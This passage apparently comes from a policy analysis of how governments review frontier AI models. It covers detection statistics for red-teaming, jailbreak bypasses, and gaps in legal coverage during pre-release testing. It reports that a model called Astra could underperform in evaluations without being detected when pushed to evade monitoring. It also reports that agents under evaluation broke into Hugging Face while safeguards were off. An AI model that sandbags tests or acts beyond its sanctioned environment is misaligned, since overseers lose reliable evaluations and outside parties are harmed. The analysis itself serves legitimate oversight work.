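All these powers depend on somebody discovering that a model is dangerous. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000, and testers try prompts at random. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of prompts, then

**chance of seeing no failure = (1 − p)ⁿ**

With 1,000 prompts, the model's chance of passing without a single failure is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90.5%.

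| Random prompts tested | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

If a model fails on one in 10,000 prompts, testers would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the public sent the model 10 million similar prompts a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

Real testers look for weaknesses, which finds problems much faster than choosing prompts at random. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to search GPT-5.6 for *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that get round a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. But more people look for weaknesses once a model is released. Fable had been through thousands of hours of attempts to bypass its safeguards, and the government still learned of a new bypass within three days of the launch.

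Attackers can also try again. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. If it blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But repeated attempts might get the account noticed and closed, and Anthropic says that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

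The same problem affects tests of what a model can do without restrictions. Suppose a model completes a difficult network attack once in every 50 attempts, on average. Testers who run it ten times have an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. Officials therefore know that a model can break into the test network if it does so during testing, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't.

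A model could also do badly on tests on purpose, which is more worrying, particularly for loss of control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers deliberately pushed it to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 did. Still, a government that relies on test scores needs to know that the model didn't underperform on purpose.

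China's filing system gives the CAC more control over releases than American or European officials have, but its published tests are poorly suited to these risks and mainly cover others. They allow up to one bad answer in ten, and passing depends on what a model writes, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it can break into a network when given the tools. Even if the standard allowed no failures, a model that failed once in 10,000 prompts would pass the minimum of 2,000 test questions 82% of the time. Officials may ask about hacking or weapons through their test accounts, but they don't publish their questions.

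### Harm before release

Lists cover products, but a model exists for weeks or months before release. During that time its developer tests it and may use it to write code or run experiments. A list that applies at release does not cover anything that goes wrong earlier, including a model doing something nobody asked for.

This has already caused harm outside a laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an incident the independent evaluator METR described in August. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company's usual safeguards were switched off for the test. Testers often have to switch safeguards off because they can't measure how dangerous a model is while a classifier blocks its attempts. The safeguards that reviewers examine before a release may therefore be switched off when the model is most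 dangerous.

The order's text could cover some of this period, since it lets developers consult the government about models still under development. But Axios reported that officials encouraged companies in August to share models as close to release as possible. That timing makes sense because an early version may behave quite differently from the final one, and officials could spend their 30 days testing something the public never gets. However, a review that late comes after most of the internal use.

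OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development, as well as before release. For Astra, these included stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model did, and a behaviour test that OpenAI required the model to pass before staff could use it.

In Europe, there is a dispute over whether the AI Act applies to internal testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover incidents like the one in July, The Next Web reported. But the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from development as well as from use.

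Neither part settles the matter. Engineers who build a simulated network aren't planning a test in the real world, even if their agents end up there, and a court might read the duty to assess development risks as applying only once a model is on sale. The case for the exemption is strongest for a new model that nobody outside the company has used, and much weaker for further tests of a model already on the market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can't punish a developer for a test that damages another company, even though it can punish one for documenting a chatbot badly.

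### A small group of companies to bind

Supporters of government review can reply that frontier developers are easier to hold to rules than the other developers that registries cover. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress. Officials would have only those three to monitor, whereas the CAC has to keep track of more than a thousand services. The companies also have offices, staff and billions of dollars within reach of American courts. All three have agreed to let government experts test models early, so officials can learn about a model before it is advertised.

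Fable shows how strong this hold can be. After one letter, a product with hundreds of millions of users lost a model the same evening, and no app store, employer or internet provider had to act. Coverage and the stopping rate were both close to 1, which is true of almost no other list.

How much use such a gate prevents then depends almost entirely on whether users can switch to another model. Switching was easy for what the Amazon researchers had shown, since Anthropic's older models stayed online and could do the same thing. But by Anthropic's account, no other model matched the full abilities of Mythos 5. A gate on a few companies works best while only those companies have the capability it restricts. Judging by how far open models trail in hacking, that lasts around half a year.

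The government has a reason to be lenient with these large companies because it wants their models for its own agencies, and the companies have the assets to fight it in court.

The government could also get access to models earlier than it does now. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic promised to expand the government's pre-release access to both its models and their safeguards, and to have its own engineers on hand during the tests. The promise covers models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and Anthropic decides which models those are.
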